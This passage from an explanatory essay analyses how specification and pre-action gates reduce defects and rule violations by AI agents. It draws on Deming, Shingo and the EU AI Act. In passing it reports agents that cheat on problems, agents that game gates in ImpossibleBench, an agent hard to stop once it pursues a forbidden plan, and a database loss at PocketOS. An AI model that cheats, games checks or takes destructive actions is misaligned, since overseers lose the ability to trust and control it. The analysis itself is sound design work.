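The near tie between 11.2 and 11 depends on the chosen numbers. A second gate removes (*N* − *S*)*c*(1 − *c*) defects, which is 4.8 here, and halving the omissions removes *S*/2, which is 5. If each gate caught half of the ordinary defects, a second gate would remove 7.5 and be the better choice. If each caught 90%, a second gate would remove only 2.7.

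The table's figures depend on two assumptions. One, which favours adding a second gate, is that the second gate is independent of the first. Reviewers often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine judges did, and if the second gate caught only 40% of what the first missed, 13.6 defects would escape instead of 11.2. The other, which favours adding requirements, is that the agent obeys every requirement the team adds. If it violated one of the five new ones, the existing gate would have an 80% chance of catching the defect, and on average 11.2 defects would escape, the same number as with a second gate.

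The calculation also weights all defects equally and leaves out the effort each change takes. A team that can write a format check in ten minutes should probably do so before spending a week interviewing customers. But if one of the ten omissions could lead the shop to admit fault for an injury, finding it may matter more than catching every misaligned button.

### Why long runs need gates

Even with a complete specification, an agent will sometimes break a rule. If it complies at each step with probability *q*, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without a violation is *q*ⁿ. At 99.9% compliance over 1,000 steps, that is

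0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So almost two runs in three would contain at least one violation. Runs of this length happen, as in Mythos 5's security exercise. To have a 95% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation, the agent could break a rule only about once in 19,500 steps.

Suppose a better specification halves the rate of violations, and a gate blocks 80% of the remaining violations before they take effect.

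| Measures | Violations that take effect, per 1,000 steps | Chance that none takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 37% |
| Better specification | 0.5 | 61% |
| Gate | 0.2 | 82% |
| Both | 0.1 | 90% |

Here the gate prevents more violations than the specification does, because every violation breaks a rule that the gate contains. The earlier calculation covered requirements missing from both the specification and the gate. The gate also has to act before each step, since a later check couldn't have saved PocketOS's database.

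The result holds only if every step is equally likely to break a rule. Most steps probably carry no risk, because reading a file or running a test is usually harmless. If only 50 of the 1,000 steps carried a 0.1% risk, the chance of finishing without breaking a rule would be about 95%, even with no gate.

Violations also tend to cluster. Anthropic found that an agent already pursuing a forbidden plan was hard to stop, and Vaid's agents often went on cheating on the next problem. If violations still averaged one per run but came in bursts of ten, about 90% of runs would be clean and the rest would have at least ten violations each. A gate that ends the run at the first violation would then help a great deal, because it would also prevent the rest of the burst.

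A gate that checks 1,000 steps can make a mistake on any of them. If it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless steps, it would interrupt each run about ten times, and people might soon approve everything it held back. An enforced limit, such as a read-only credential, avoids these mistakes for actions the agent never needs. If the agent can see the gate's results, it may also start aiming for whatever passes, as agents did in ImpossibleBench.

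### Inspection and quality at source

Manufacturers debated prevention and inspection long before AI agents existed. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming told managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". He argued that inspection comes too late, because the factory has already paid to make the defective product, and that managers should improve the process that causes the defects.

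Deming also distrusted second inspectors. If two people check the same item, each may rely on the other to be careful, and the result can be worse than with one inspector. In the earlier calculation, this means that adding a second gate can lower *c* for the first. Language models don't become complacent in quite this way, but people who approve an agent's actions might if they know an automatic check has already passed those actions.

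Deming didn't reject all inspection. He accepted it where mistakes are inevitable but intolerable, and gave paperwork in banks as an example. He also offered a rule for deciding. If *k*₁ is the cost of inspecting one item, *k*₂ the cost of letting a defective one through and *p* the share that are defective, a factory should inspect every item when

p > k₁ / k₂

and none when *p* is lower. Suppose that it takes the kitchenware shop two minutes to check a refund and three hours to put a wrong one right. The threshold is then 1/90, or about 1.1%. If the agent gets 3% of refunds wrong, staff should check them all, and if it gets 0.5% wrong, they should check none. The rule assumes that inspection catches every defect and that the error rate is stable, which a model update could change overnight. For a mistake that nobody can reverse, *k*₂ is so large that checking is nearly always worthwhile.

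The Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo wanted to check every item, but earlier in production. In *Zero Quality Control* (1986), he argued that people will always make errors but that a factory can stop those errors from becoming defects. In his best-known example, workers assembling a small switch sometimes forgot to insert one of its two springs. Shingo had them put both springs in a dish first. If a spring was left in the dish, the worker knew at once that the switch was incomplete.

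Shingo called this *source inspection* because it looks for the conditions that produce a defect before the defect occurs. SPOQ's plan check is quite close to it. The shop's refund tool, which rejects a second refund on the same order, resembles the physical devices Shingo used to make mistakes impossible. His approach shows that prevention and inspection are not opposites, since the dish of springs does both.

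The comparison has limits. People who make switches know that each one needs two springs, but people who specify an agent's work are often still working out what they want. Inspection was also expensive when a person had to examine each item. A program can check the format of a million messages for almost nothing, so Deming's objection to the cost is much weaker for automatic checks.

### The order in the EU AI Act

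The EU AI Act puts design first for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to identify risks, then eliminate or reduce them through design and development as far as technically feasible. For risks they cannot eliminate, providers must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. They must also give the organisations that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

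"Design and development" can include a narrower credential, a differently trained model or a gate built into the product, so the article doesn't quite require providers to write specifications before building gates. It suggests that a provider shouldn't leave an agent with an unnecessary power to delete records and rely on staff to reject bad requests, if removing the power is feasible. The article also requires testing, and a separate article requires human oversight, so good design doesn't excuse a provider from checking.

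These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. In 2026 the EU agreed amendments that moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. An agent that refunds broken mugs would probably fall outside both groups.
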